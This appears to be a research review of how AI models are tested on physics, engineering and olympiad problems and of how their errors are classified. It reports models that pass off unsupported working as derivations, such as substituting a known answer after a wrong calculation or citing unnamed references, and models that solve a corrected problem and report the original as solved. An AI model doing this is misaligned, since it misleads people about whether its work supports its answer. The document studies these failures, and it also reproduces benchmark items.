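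Changing the numbers in a problem can also make the situation it describes impossible. *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026) lists violated conservation laws and implausible results among the faults of generated physics problems. Wu and colleagues ran an extra plausibility check on the problems whose values they had changed using rules.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, deliberately wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems in which one changed value or assumption makes the second version impossible. In some pairs, the new load is more than the beam can carry, so the state described can't exist. Three recent Claude models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. If a benchmark's program had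 created the flaw by accident and calculated the "correct" answer from the old formula, those replies would probably have been marked wrong, and the lower score on altered versions would have looked like evidence of memorisation.

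## Separating mathematical difficulty from domain knowledge

Changing the numbers in a problem can show that a correct answer depended on memory, but it doesn't show why a model gets a problem wrong. The topic doesn't show this either, because later textbook chapters have harder mathematics, less familiar concepts and notation, longer solutions and often more diagrams than early ones. If a model does well on resistors and badly on capacitors, any of these differences could be the cause. A low score on an advanced topic isn't by itself evidence that the model struggles with advanced mathematics.

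### A circuit problem in four steps

Suppose a 10-microfarad capacitor is charged to 12 volts. At time zero, a switch connects it through a 2,000-ohm resistor to a 4-volt source. The problem is to find the current into the capacitor's positive terminal after 20 milliseconds.

1. **Choosing the laws.** The voltages around the loop add up to zero. The current into a capacitor is C·dv/dt, its capacitance times the rate at which its voltage rises. The voltage can't jump, so it starts at 12 volts.
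2. **Setting up the equation.** Together, the laws give RC·dv/dt + v = 4 with v(0) = 12, where RC = 2,000 × 0.00001 = 0.02 seconds.
3. **Solving it.** The voltage is v = 4 + 8e^(−t/0.02), so the current is −0.004e^(−t/0.02), or −0.00147 after 0.02 seconds.
4. **Interpreting sign and unit.** The answer is −1.47 milliamperes. The minus sign means that current flows out of the positive terminal, because the capacitor is discharging.

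A mistake at any step produces a plausible number:

| Step | Mistake | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the laws | Starts the voltage at zero, as in the usual textbook example | +0.74 mA |
| Setting up | Connects the source the wrong way round | −2.94 mA |
| Solving | Multiplies by 0.02 in the exponent instead of dividing | −4.00 mA |
| Interpreting | Drops the minus sign | +1.47 mA |

All four answers score zero, although only the misplaced 0.02 is a mistake in mathematics. To find out which step a model gets wrong, a researcher can do some of the steps for it. One version of the problem could list the laws above the question. Another could leave out the circuit and ask for 0.00001 × y′(0.02), given that 0.02y′ + y = 4 and y(0) = 12. A model that solves only this last version can do the calculus but not all the steps before and after it.

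### EngiBench and its rewritten problems

*EngiBench* applies this idea to 1,760 engineering problems at three levels, which it illustrates with a drone. A Level 1 problem takes one step, such as finding the energy a drone uses if it draws 200 watts for 30 minutes (200 watts × 1,800 seconds = 360,000 joules). A Level 2 problem takes several steps but still has one answer. For example, the solver must decide whether an 8,000 mAh, 11.1-volt battery can power a 6-kilometre flight at 30 km/h. The first half is uphill and takes 20% more power than the flat second half, which takes 180 watts. The flight uses 39.6 watt-hours and the battery holds 88.8, so the battery is sufficient. Level 3 tasks are open-ended, such as designing a delivery drone that balances range, payload and cost.

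The Level 1 and Level 2 problems come partly from university assignments and exams, but also from general question sets such as GSM8K and MATH, which the researchers filtered for engineering content. A language model then wrote three further versions of each problem, and people checked them:

- The *altered* version has new wording, new numbers or both, and keeps the logic of the original.
- The version *with domain knowledge supplied* lists the formulas, constants, unit conversions and assumptions that the problem needs, and then repeats the original question word for word.
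- The *pure mathematics* version drops the engineering context and keeps only numbers, variables and operations. If the problem depends on a fact such as a reaction ratio, only the resulting number appears.

Sixteen models, none newer than mid-2025, had these average accuracies:

| | Original | Altered | Knowledge supplied | Pure mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 82.9% | 81.5% | 85.5% | 89.4% |
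| Level 2 | 66.6% | 61.6% | 68.6% | 79.2% |

*EngiBench* attributes the drop in performance on altered problems to models matching surface patterns instead of reasoning. But the instructions for rewriting the problems also called for an answer "as difficult as possible", so some altered problems may be harder than the originals.

Supplying the formulas should help a model that can use them but fails to recall them. It also tells the model which formulas to use, because the list contains only relevant ones. If Ohm's law is printed above a question about a resistor, the model no longer has to recognise that it applies. The list may also state an assumption that the original problem left out, such as no heat loss, in which case part of any gain in score comes from fixing the question.

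Even with all this help, the gain may be small. In *EngiBench*, the Level 2 gain is 7.0 points over the altered version but 2.0 points over the original. The dataset has a knowledge-supplied version of each, and the paper doesn't specify which one the models received, so either figure could be the fair comparison.

The largest gain comes with the pure mathematics version. *EngiBench* concludes that the main difficulty in engineering problems is translating a description into mathematics, not the computation. However, the rewriting often does more than translate. In one example, a platform 2 metres wide sinks 0.01 metres under a load of 60 kilograms, and the solver has to find its length. The solver must know that the load equals the weight of the extra water displaced, express the volume of that water in terms of the unknown length, and rearrange. The pure mathematics version requires only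 the division 60/(2 × 0.01 × 1,000), which is 3. The gap between the two versions therefore combines the difficulty of knowing the law, setting up the equation and doing the algebra.

The averages don't support the conclusion well either. At Level 2, the models got 33.4% of the original problems wrong and 20.8% wrong in pure mathematical form, so removing the engineering context eliminated little more than a third of the errors. The proportion is about the same at Level 1, where the models still got 10.6% of the mathematical versions wrong even though these problems should need only one step. Smaller models may have made arithmetic errors, but a faulty rewriting or a wrong reference answer would have the same effect on the score.

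The averages also hide a large difference between models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.3% on the altered Level 2 problems and 69.4% on the purely mathematical versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash already scored above 80% on the originals, and no rewriting changed its score by more than about four points, so the engineering context evidently made little difference for the stronger model.

Large models scored above 85% on chemical and biological problems but only 60% to 70% on systems and control. Systems and control was still the weakest field when the problems were put in purely mathematical form, and supplying formulas helped little there. The low scores are therefore more likely to come from the field's mathematics, or the length of its calculations, than from missing engineering knowledge.

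Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with the reference, and people settled their disagreements. The judges were told to accept a matching number without a unit in calculation problems, so the marking barely tests one of the four steps. Both judges were also among the models under test, although each gave the right verdict on more than 98% of 300 answers that people checked.

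Level 3 has 43 tasks from mathematical modelling contests, with solutions marked from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the models at 7.1, while the human solutions, which included prize-winning entries, scored 8.7. The models did relatively well at picking out relevant information and worse at handling uncertainty and applying specialist knowledge. The researchers considered the supplied-knowledge and pure mathematics versions impractical for open-ended tasks, so the rewriting method can't show what causes the gap between the models and the human solutions.

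### Leaving the calculation to software

Researchers can also have the language model set up the problem and a program solve it. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) does this with 84 kinds of mechanical system. The model reads a description and writes Python code that builds the system in a simulation program, which then calculates the motion. For a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging spheres that knock into each other, the model has to create the spheres, hang each one at a fixed distance from the ceiling and add contact between neighbours, but it doesn't have to solve any equations of motion. The researchers then compare the structure and motion of the model's system with those of an expert's version.

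On systems of rigid bodies, the strongest proprietary model had a success rate of 91.4%, and the best open-weight model had a rate of 86.0%. These rates suggest that turning text into a mechanical model is no longer the main obstacle, but the descriptions leave little to decide. The cradle task gives the position of every sphere, specifies that the spheres should be treated as point masses, and names the type of connection. Systems with flexible parts, which also require the model to produce exact three-dimensional shapes, were considerably harder.

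Modelling contests leave more decisions to the solver. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, divided the work on 97 problems from a Chinese postgraduate contest into seven stages and scored language models out of 10 on each stage. The language models came close to experts at identifying and formulating the problem. They scored about 4 to 6 for making assumptions, building the mathematical model and solving it, and only 2 to 3 for writing code and checking the results.

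This can be partly reconciled with the conclusion of *EngiBench*, which looks like the opposite. Building the mathematical model is the stage closest to writing down the circuit equation, and the language models were mediocre at it. The researchers, with help from experts, had also split each problem into subtasks before the language models saw it, which did some of the formulating for them.

### Kinds of error in quantum field theory

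Scores on QFT-Bench don't fall from standard topics to specialised ones, as they should if advanced mathematics were the main obstacle. Supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between two basic kinds of particle, and conformal field theory, which studies systems that look the same at every scale, are usually taught in more advanced courses than the quantization of fields or quantum electrodynamics. Averaged over the 39 models Liu and colleagues tested, accuracy was about 86% on both conformal field theory and quantization, 81% on quantum electrodynamics and 80% on supersymmetry. Accuracy was lowest, at 65%, on renormalization, a standard topic in a first graduate course, but that figure comes from only six problems.

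To find out why models failed, Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 sort the wrong responses into four categories. A *conceptual* error is wrong physics or a wrong method. A *calculation* error is a mistake in carrying out the right method. A *strong-prior* error is the use of a familiar formula or convention instead of the one the problem specifies. An *instruction-following* error is a failure to give the requested quantity in the requested form. The table gives the published shares alongside approximate rates per 100 attempts, calculated from the models' accuracies.

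| Category | Share of failures, better half of models | Share of failures, other models | Per 100 attempts, better half | Per 100 attempts, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% | 1.2 | 15.4 |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Strong-prior | 23.4% | 13.4% | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Instruction-following | 31.5% | 20.8% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Better models fall back on familiar results less often than weaker ones, in about 1% of attempts compared with 4%. These errors make up a larger share of the better models' failures because those models fail only about 5% of the time and their conceptual errors have become rarer still.

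Kimi K3 made a strong-prior error when it rescaled the charge that it had correctly derived. The problem specifies a transformation of the fields and asks for the conserved charge that belongs to it. The correct answer is

Q/e + θeg/8π²,

where e is the strength of the interaction, θ is a parameter of the theory, and Q and g are quantities that the problem defines from the electric and magnetic fields. Kimi K3 reached this expression and then multiplied everything by e, which turned the first term into the electric charge in its usual normalization. The problem had already fixed a different normalization, so the final answer, Q + θe²g/8π², was wrong.

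The other categories are less clear-cut than their names suggest. Liu and colleagues illustrate conceptual errors with a problem in which GPT-5.6-Luna had to count lines in a Feynman diagram, a drawing of how particles interact. Each internal line should count twice because it has two ends. The model did this for one kind of particle but counted the other kind's internal lines only once, which could equally well be a slip in counting. Their example of a calculation error is a response in which GPT-5.6-Terra got twice the correct value for a squared mass because it overlooked that the field was not in its standard normalization, which takes knowledge of field theory to notice.

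The instructions to Opus 5 also affect the shares. It had to give each failure exactly one label and use "conceptual" only when no other label fitted. The specialists who checked Opus 5's marking did not check these labels. Doubtful cases can't easily explain such a large fall in conceptual errors, but differences of a few points between categories mean little.

### Mechanics, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism

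In undergraduate physics, too, model performance does not simply decline as the mathematical level rises. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 exam-style problems, ten from each of three subjects, but used only 18 of them for the newest models. Each model attempted each of its problems three times, and people marked the solutions with a mark scheme.

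| Model | Classical mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 85.1% | 55.7% |
| o1 | 90.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| o3-mini | 99.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 (18 problems) | 98.7% | 100% | 98.0% |

Quantum mechanics is the most abstract of the three subjects, yet four of the six models from 2024 and early 2025 scored higher there than in mechanics, and the other two scored within 0.2 points of their mechanics results. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that the subject's algebraic style suits language models, but they didn't test this explanation.

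They trace the weakness in electromagnetism to particular problems. One required reading a circuit diagram, and the four oldest models placed resistors on the wrong branches and scored 12% to 15%. Another ended with a question about the direction of a current. The models calculated the rest correctly but misapplied the right-hand rule and lost one mark out of 11. In a third, the mark scheme required a statement that light is an electromagnetic wave, which models tended to assume without stating.

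These problems explain only part of the gap. The circuit problem is worth 11 of the 88 marks for electromagnetism, and failing it lowered each of the oldest models' scores by about 11 percentage points. That is roughly half of what o1 lost, but a quarter of what GPT-4o lost. Most of GPT-4o's losses must have come from other problems, and the subject scores don't show whether the vector calculus, the physics or something else caused them.

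Here too, models used familiar forms in place of the correct ones. In a relativity problem that required the inverse Lorentz transformation, which converts measurements back to the first observer's frame, early models applied the standard one. In a separate test with diagrams, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a horizontal force on a block as pointing along the slope, the more common arrangement in textbooks. Gemini 3.0 Pro read the same diagrams almost without error, and scored 100% in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96.3% in quantum mechanics.

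### How the failures changed from 2024 to 2026

In early 2025, scores in theoretical physics still fell sharply with the level of the problem. Chung and colleagues sorted the 57 problems of TPBench into five levels and had each model attempt every problem five times. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| Level | GPT-4o | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy undergraduate | 75% | 97% |
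| Undergraduate | 86% | 100% |
| Easy graduate | 25% | 87% |
| Graduate | 9% | 57% |
| Research | 0% | 15% |

Chung and colleagues found that the models knew a great deal of physics. They often recalled definitions that a problem had left out and set the problem up correctly, but then dropped minus signs and factors of i, or used an approximation outside the range where it holds. To test the mathematics alone, the researchers gave o1 and o3-mini a single step from a solution, a series expansion with no physics in it. In most attempts, both models stopped the expansion too early and got it wrong. When the prompt told models to write code for the algebra program SymPy, they could produce the correct result.

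Mathematics was clearly an obstacle then, but it was harder to remove than this example suggests. When the researchers had models check each step of whole problems with SymPy, results barely improved, and the checks often disrupted the models' reasoning.

Models also make strong-prior errors on TPBench. In one problem, the interaction between two particles had an extra factor of 1/√2. A model recalled the published result for the usual form and left the factor out.

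By autumn 2026, twelve models had scored above 95% on QFT-Bench. This test is much easier than TPBench for the same model. GPT-4o scored 57.3% on QFT-Bench, compared with 9% on TPBench's graduate problems and 0% on its research problems. The newer scores therefore don't show that models improved from 15% to 95% on research problems. It is fairer to compare scores within QFT-Bench, where OpenAI's models improved from 57.3% for GPT-4o to 100% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

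Scores fell just as sharply in thermodynamics, although its mathematics is much simpler. GPT-4o averaged 87.1% on Loubet and colleagues' 13 easy problems and 55.2% on their nine advanced ones. Scores for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Le Chat also fell, by 21 to 41 points. One of the advanced problems follows water from two tanks through a heat exchanger, a mixer, a pump and a nozzle. The flow out of the nozzle is density times speed times area, 1,000 × 30 × 0.00002 = 0.6 kilograms per second, and the other parts need only energy balances and similar arithmetic. The difficulty is keeping track of the water in seven different states.

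The half-point deductions show the same thing. Of GPT-4o's 264 on the advanced problems, 156 were for losing track of the problem's context, 71 for wrong assumptions, 27 for wrong equations and only one for a numerical error.

All five models in the main test failed one of the easy problems. It describes a gas that exchanges no heat with its surroundings, but it doesn't specify that the process is reversible, meaning that it could be run backwards to return both the gas and its surroundings to their original state. The best-known formula for this situation holds only for reversible processes. The models treated the process as reversible in all 15 attempts.

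A few months later, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025), in *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, gave o3 a real exam that 90 students had just taken. One student got an A and 58% failed. o3 scored above 90% in three runs, better than any student. The examiners give most of the points for analysing a problem and formulating the equations, and few for the numerical result, so the score is good evidence that o3 could do what the earlier models could not. Its only major mistake concerned the thermal properties of a fluid with constant density, which the researchers describe as a fairly special topic.

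The two thermodynamics studies used different models and problems. The exam also required students to read and draw diagrams, while the earlier problems had no diagrams. The improvement is real because the exam was harder than the advanced problems, but we don't know how large it is.

### Which claims the evidence supports

Little evidence supports the general claim that models fail at coursework because it uses advanced mathematics. If the claim were true, models would score lower in quantum mechanics than in mechanics, and they would score high on thermodynamics problems that need only arithmetic. Mathematics did limit the models of 2024 and early 2025 on graduate problems, as the isolated series expansion shows, and it probably still limits weaker models.

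There is even less evidence that models mostly lack formulas and facts. Giving them exactly the right formulas raised average scores on Level 2 problems by 2 to 7 points, and some of that gain came from being told which formulas apply. Models do have gaps in specialist knowledge, as o3's mistake shows, but these gaps seem to account for few of their errors in coursework.

Setting up the problem was a serious weakness in the older and smaller models. The strongest models of 2026 have high success rates on rigid-body systems and quantum field theory, which suggests that this weakness has mostly disappeared on problems that state their assumptions in full. How well these models choose assumptions themselves is much less certain.

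The evidence is broadest for models' tendency to replace what a problem specifies with something more familiar. This tendency appears in mechanics, thermodynamics and particle physics, at every level from first-year problems to early research, and in models from 2024 to 2026. Donaldson et al. and Chung et al. both attribute it to familiar forms appearing more often in the training data. That is plausible, but neither group measured how often those forms appear.

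A more direct test would change only one thing at a time. The equation 0.02y′ + y = 4 also describes a small sensor that cools from 12 to 4 degrees in moving air. A benchmark could pose the same mathematics as a circuit problem and as a cooling problem, so the calculus could not explain any difference in scores. It could also keep the circuit but replace the constant source with one that varies over time, which makes the mathematics harder without adding a new physical law. With enough pairs, and several runs of each, researchers could measure the effects of mathematics and subject matter separately.

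## What the steps of a solution show that the final answer does not

Researchers have to examine the steps of a solution to find where it went wrong, or to check whether the working supports a correct final answer. To do this for CFE-Bench, Gao and colleagues divided each reference solution into *reasoning units*. Each unit is one step, written as a sub-question with a checkable answer.

### Turning a solution into sub-questions

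A small GPT model proposes the units, following two main rules. A sub-question must not contain its own answer, so "Use the value 10 N" is not allowed. It must also be answerable from the problem and the steps before it. Human annotators then check that each sub-question is clear and that its answer is correct.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the result with a problem about two metal plates of area A, joined by a wire. Between them is a slab of thickness s, made of a leaky insulator with permittivity ε and conductivity σ. Electric charge initially fills the slab evenly, with density ρ₀, and then leaks away. The problem asks for the current i in the wire. The reference solution becomes eleven units, shortened here:

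| Step | Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Express the current density in terms of the field E at one plate | i/A = σE + ε ∂E/∂t |
| 2 | Use Gauss's law to relate E to the charge density ρ | E = ρs/2ε |
| 3 to 5 | Differentiate, substitute and simplify | i/A = (σs/2ε)ρ + (s/2) ∂ρ/∂t |
| 6 and 7 | State how the charge decays, and how fast | ρ = ρ₀e^(−t/τ), with τ = ε/σ |
| 8 and 9 | Differentiate and substitute | i/A = (σs/2ε)ρ₀e^(−t/τ) − (σs/2ε)ρ₀e^(−t/τ) |
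| 10 | Combine the two terms | i/A = 0 |
| 11 | State the current | i = 0 |

These steps vary widely in difficulty. Step 2 takes some physics, while step 10 subtracts a term from itself and step 11 repeats the result. A physicist could skip all eleven by noticing that the arrangement looks the same in a mirror, but the mirror image reverses the current, so the current has to be zero. The number of steps therefore depends on the problem, the method chosen, and how finely someone divides the solution.

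### The single-step test

Gao and colleagues used these units to study the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed, including 126 of the 305 text problems. In the single-step test, the model attempts each sub-question eight times, given the problem and all earlier steps with their correct answers. Its average accuracy at each position in the solution was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9 on text problems, and similar, with some dips, on problems with images. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to derive correct intermediate results and carry them through a long solution, and that a lack of skill at individual steps is not the main obstacle.

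An accuracy of 0.85 sounds high, but a typical solution has about eleven steps. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and one mistake spoils the answer, the chances are:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 11 steps are correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 9% |
| 85% | 17% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that gets 85% of steps right would thus fail five problems out of six, even if it had no special difficulty carrying results forward. Small improvements in step accuracy also greatly improve the chance of an error-free solution. That chance drops below one half at the fifth step when step accuracy is 85%, but not until the fourteenth when it is 95%.

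The same average could also come from a different pattern. Suppose every failed problem contains one step that the model can never do, because it lacks a fact or a method, and the model gets the other ten right. Its single-step accuracy would be 10/11, or 91%. If the impossible step came early in some problems and late in others, accuracy would look high at every position, even though a missing skill caused every failure. Gao and colleagues ran each step eight times, so their data could be used to tell the two patterns apart. Steps that fail once or twice out of eight would suggest ordinary slips, while steps that fail every time would suggest gaps in knowledge or errors in the reference solution.

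Errors in the reference solutions matter here because the test covers only problems the model failed, which probably include most of the problems with wrong answer keys. If the reference answer for a step is also wrong, a correct answer to that step is marked wrong.

### Do errors really multiply?

The calculation for eleven steps assumes that step accuracy stays constant, which is often untrue. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Most of the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.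 With a constant accuracy of 99%, it would have completed 15 turns without a mistake 86% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing the model's earlier replies with invented ones and varying how many were wrong. Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell somewhat even when all the earlier replies were correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that think before they answer. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 of these additions in a single reply. Gemini 3 Flash is also a thinking model, so mistakes leading to more mistakes seems a less likely explanation for its CFE-Bench failures, although a step in electromagnetism is much harder than an addition.

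Models can also go wrong earlier in long problems than a fixed error rate per step would predict. *seqBench* (2025) reports that an error at, say, the fifth step is much more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. But a model may notice a mistake and correct it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a related point, that multiplying per-step success rates fits the results poorly when a model can look back over its own output.

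The 17% is therefore only a rough estimate of how often Gemini 3 Flash would solve an eleven-step problem. It still undermines the conclusion that single steps are not the main obstacle, because at an accuracy of 0.8 to 0.9 per step, single-step errors could easily cause most of the failures.

### What an intermediate answer gives away

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the model parts of the solution and asked for the final answer. They used four conditions, which look like this for step 2 of the plate problem:

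| Condition | What the model receives along with the problem |
|---|---|
| Steps so far, with answers | Sub-questions 1 and 2, i/A = σE + ε ∂E/∂t, and E = ρs/2ε |
| Steps so far, questions only | Sub-questions 1 and 2 |
| One step, with its answer | Sub-question 2 and E = ρs/2ε |
| One step, question only | Sub-question 2 |

They repeated this for each step, with eight attempts per condition. Supplying the answers consistently helped more than supplying only the questions, and the difference was largest around the middle of the solutions. A single step with its answer was nearly as useful as a long series of sub-questions without answers. A single sub-question without its answer helped little.

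Gao and colleagues infer that the model can often use a correct intermediate result but has trouble producing one. That fits the data, but an intermediate answer does more than save the model one step. The formula for i/A after step 5 already combines the right laws, so a model that receives it no longer has to choose them. The model can also check its work against the formula, because a different result for the same quantity means something is wrong. If the problem is ambiguous, the intermediate answer may reveal which convention the instructor used. From step 10 onwards, it also reveals the final answer.

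The single sub-questions may have been at a disadvantage simply because some of them refer to steps the model could not see. Six of the eleven sub-questions in the plate problem refer to other steps by number. Step 5, for example, asks the model to simplify "the expression from Step 4", which tells a model almost nothing if it hasn't been given Step 4. If the researchers inserted such sub-questions as written, the poor result shows little about the value of a good question. Comparing the whole series of steps with and without answers is fairer, since every reference makes sense when all the steps are included.

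Adding an answer to a prompt can change a model's performance even when the answer contains no useful information. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired unrelated mathematics problems and measured success on the second. Across four DeepSeek models, the success rate averaged 36.2% when the prompt included nothing from the first problem and 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may explain the rise. CFE-Bench's hints do concern the problem being solved, but their format could also have had some effect.

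Rerunning each failed problem without a hint would have been a useful fifth condition, because part of the success after a hint is luck. The cap on thinking tokens was also the same for a whole solution as for a single step. If the model ran out of tokens on some long problems, any hint that shortened the work would have helped.

### Longer solutions

Gao and colleagues also counted the steps in the model's solutions. On text problems, these averaged 12.20 steps, compared with 10.73 in the reference solutions. On problems with images, the averages were 13.86 and 11.72. Gao and colleagues describe the extra steps as inefficient and as additional opportunities for error.

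That would be true if every extra step could spoil the answer. With an accuracy of 85% per step, 1.47 more steps would reduce the chance of success by about a fifth. But an extra step may be a line of algebra that the instructor left out, or a check, such as substituting the result back into the original equation, which can help if the model acts on it sensibly. Harder problems could also make solutions both longer and less accurate, without the length causing the errors.

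The published averages give little sign that the extra steps do harm. On text problems, the model's solutions were 1.71 steps longer than the reference solutions when it failed, and the overall averages imply that they were about 1.3 steps longer when it succeeded. This difference of 0.4 steps is small, since solution lengths typically vary by about four steps between problems. On problems with images, the model's solutions were about 2.1 steps longer whether it succeeded or failed. A better test would have the same model solve the same problems at different lengths. The small Qwen models that researchers trained to write briefly come close to such a test, and they scored no higher than the original model did when it had enough room to finish.

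### Correct answers without supporting work

The steps can also show that a correct answer is unsupported, as when the wrong formula iR² gave the correct 8 watts in the resistor problem. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from the opposite case, in which a model reasons correctly but then rounds badly or copies the wrong multiple-choice option. Kimi K3's rescaled charge resembled the latter.

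In QFT-Bench, Liu and colleagues call a response *unfaithful* if its final answer is correct but its working doesn't support that answer. Claude Opus 5 judged this using the reference solution and a set of rules. A response is unfaithful if two errors cancel out, or if the model flips a sign without explanation to match a known result. Harmless typos, skipped steps and mistakes that the model corrects don't count. Each model's rate is the share of its correct answers that were judged unfaithful. Responses with too little working to assess don't count as unfaithful, so a model can avoid the label by writing very little.

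One example comes from conformal field theory. The task is to find the *Kac determinant* for two quantum states, which is the determinant of the table of their inner products. It depends on two numbers, h and c. The correct table is

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 4h + c/2 | 6h |
| **State 2** | 6h | 4h(2h + 1) |

Llama 4 Maverick calculated the bottom-right entry as 28h² + 8h. It then wrote the correct entry, 4h(2h + 1), in the table as if the two expressions were equal, and obtained the correct determinant. It did not explain where the correct entry came from. With h = 1 and c = 1, the correct entry is 12 and the determinant is 4.5 × 12 − 6 × 6 = 18. The model's calculation gives 36, which would make the determinant 126.

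Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar when it had to find the *central charge*, a number that characterises such a theory, as a function of a parameter λ. Its last displayed calculation simplifies to a central charge of 2 for every λ. In the next line, it cites "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gives the correct formula, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which equals −26 when λ = 2.

Across 39 models and three evaluations, an average of 7.2% of correct answers were unfaithful. The rate was roughly 20% to 40% for Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. If 20% to 40% of Llama 4 Maverick's correct answers lacked support, not counting them would lower its score from 74.7% to between 45% and 60%.

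### How reliable is the 7.2%?

The three specialists who checked Opus 5's marking of final answers on 60 responses also checked its faithfulness labels, and they agreed with only 73% of those. GPT-5.6 agreed with the specialists on 67%. An error rate of 27% is a serious problem when the rate of unfaithful responses is only about 7%. If that were the true rate, a judge that called every response faithful would be right about 93% of the time.

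Correcting a measured rate requires two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of unfaithful responses that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of faithful ones that it correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, a measured rate of 7.2% would mean a true rate of 2.9%. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99%, the same measured rate would mean a true rate of 21%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) illustrates how false alarms can make up a large part of a low measured rate. If 0.1% of items are violations and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of its detections are false. Missed defects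 can instead make the measured rate too low. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) finds only about a fifth of defects, so if it reports a defect in 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%.

The overall agreement of 73% combines the two kinds of error, but arithmetic suggests that the judge misses unfaithful responses more often than it raises false alarms. Suppose the 73% applied to the same responses as the 7.2%, and that the only labels were faithful and unfaithful. Out of 100 responses, the judge would flag about 7, and its labels would differ from the specialists' on 27. At most 7 of those differences could be false alarms, so the judge would have missed at least 20 unfaithful responses. By the specialists' labels, between 20% and 34% of the responses would be unfaithful.

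This estimate isn't usable, because the expert check differed from the main measurement. The 60 responses included some with wrong final answers, and the judge had a third label for insufficient working. Some disagreements may have been about whether a response showed enough steps, which would leave the 7.2% unchanged. But readers can't accept both published figures without qualification.

The near-zero rates of the strongest models also suggest an undercount, because a judge that often raised false alarms would have flagged some of their responses too. If its false-alarm rate is similar for all models, most of what it flagged in the Llama responses was real, and the main uncertainty is how much it missed. It may have missed more in the responses of strong models, where the gaps are probably subtler and the writing better. This could explain part of the trend Liu and colleagues found, in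 which faithfulness rises almost in line with ability.

A better expert check would need many more unfaithful responses. About 52 of the 60 responses probably had correct answers, and at a rate of 7.2% only about four of those would be unfaithful, far too few to estimate sensitivity. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends the correction only when the checked sample is large enough and representative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the formula becomes unstable for weak judges because its denominator approaches zero.

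### Olympiad problems marked by people

Human marking of mathematics problems has produced a much higher rate. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, studied solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models from early 2025, to competition problems. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience marked the reasoning, and each label went through three rounds of review by different people. These are the results for the 146 problems that ask for an answer instead of a proof:

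| Source | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 (80.1%) | 58 (39.7%) |

Only 49.6% of the correct answers had sound reasoning behind them. The main error in the flawed solutions was most often a logical fallacy (59.8%), followed by guessing (34.1%).

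Some of the flawed solutions are plainly wrong. In one geometry problem, a triangle has sides AB = 5 and AC > 5, and the bisector of angle A meets the opposite side at D. E is the foot of the perpendicular from B to the bisector, and AE = 3. The task is to find ED × (AC + AB)/(AC − AB). A correct calculation gives ED = 3(AC − 5)/(AC + 5), so the answer is 3 whatever the length of AC. The model misplaced C and obtained 5(AC − 3)/(AC − 5), then wrote that this "simplifies to" 3, although the expression depends on AC and equals 7 when AC is 10.

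Other solutions reach the right answer without proving it. One problem asks for all non-negative integers n and m with (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m². The model tried n from 0 to 6, looked at a few more cases, and concluded that n = 0 is the only solution. That answer is correct, but the checks don't rule out larger values of n.

The marking was also very strict in places. In another problem, a station uses four passwords and each week picks one at random from the three it didn't use the week before. It uses password A in week 1, and the task is to find the probability that it uses A in week 7. The model correctly reasoned that each week's probability is one third of the chance that A was not in use the week before. It applied this rule six times and got the correct answer, 61/243. It then tried to confirm the result with a general formula, but made two sign errors that cancelled out. Guo and colleagues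 count the solution as flawed. Under the rules of QFT-Bench, it would probably count as faithful, because a side remark that doesn't affect the result doesn't make a response unfaithful.

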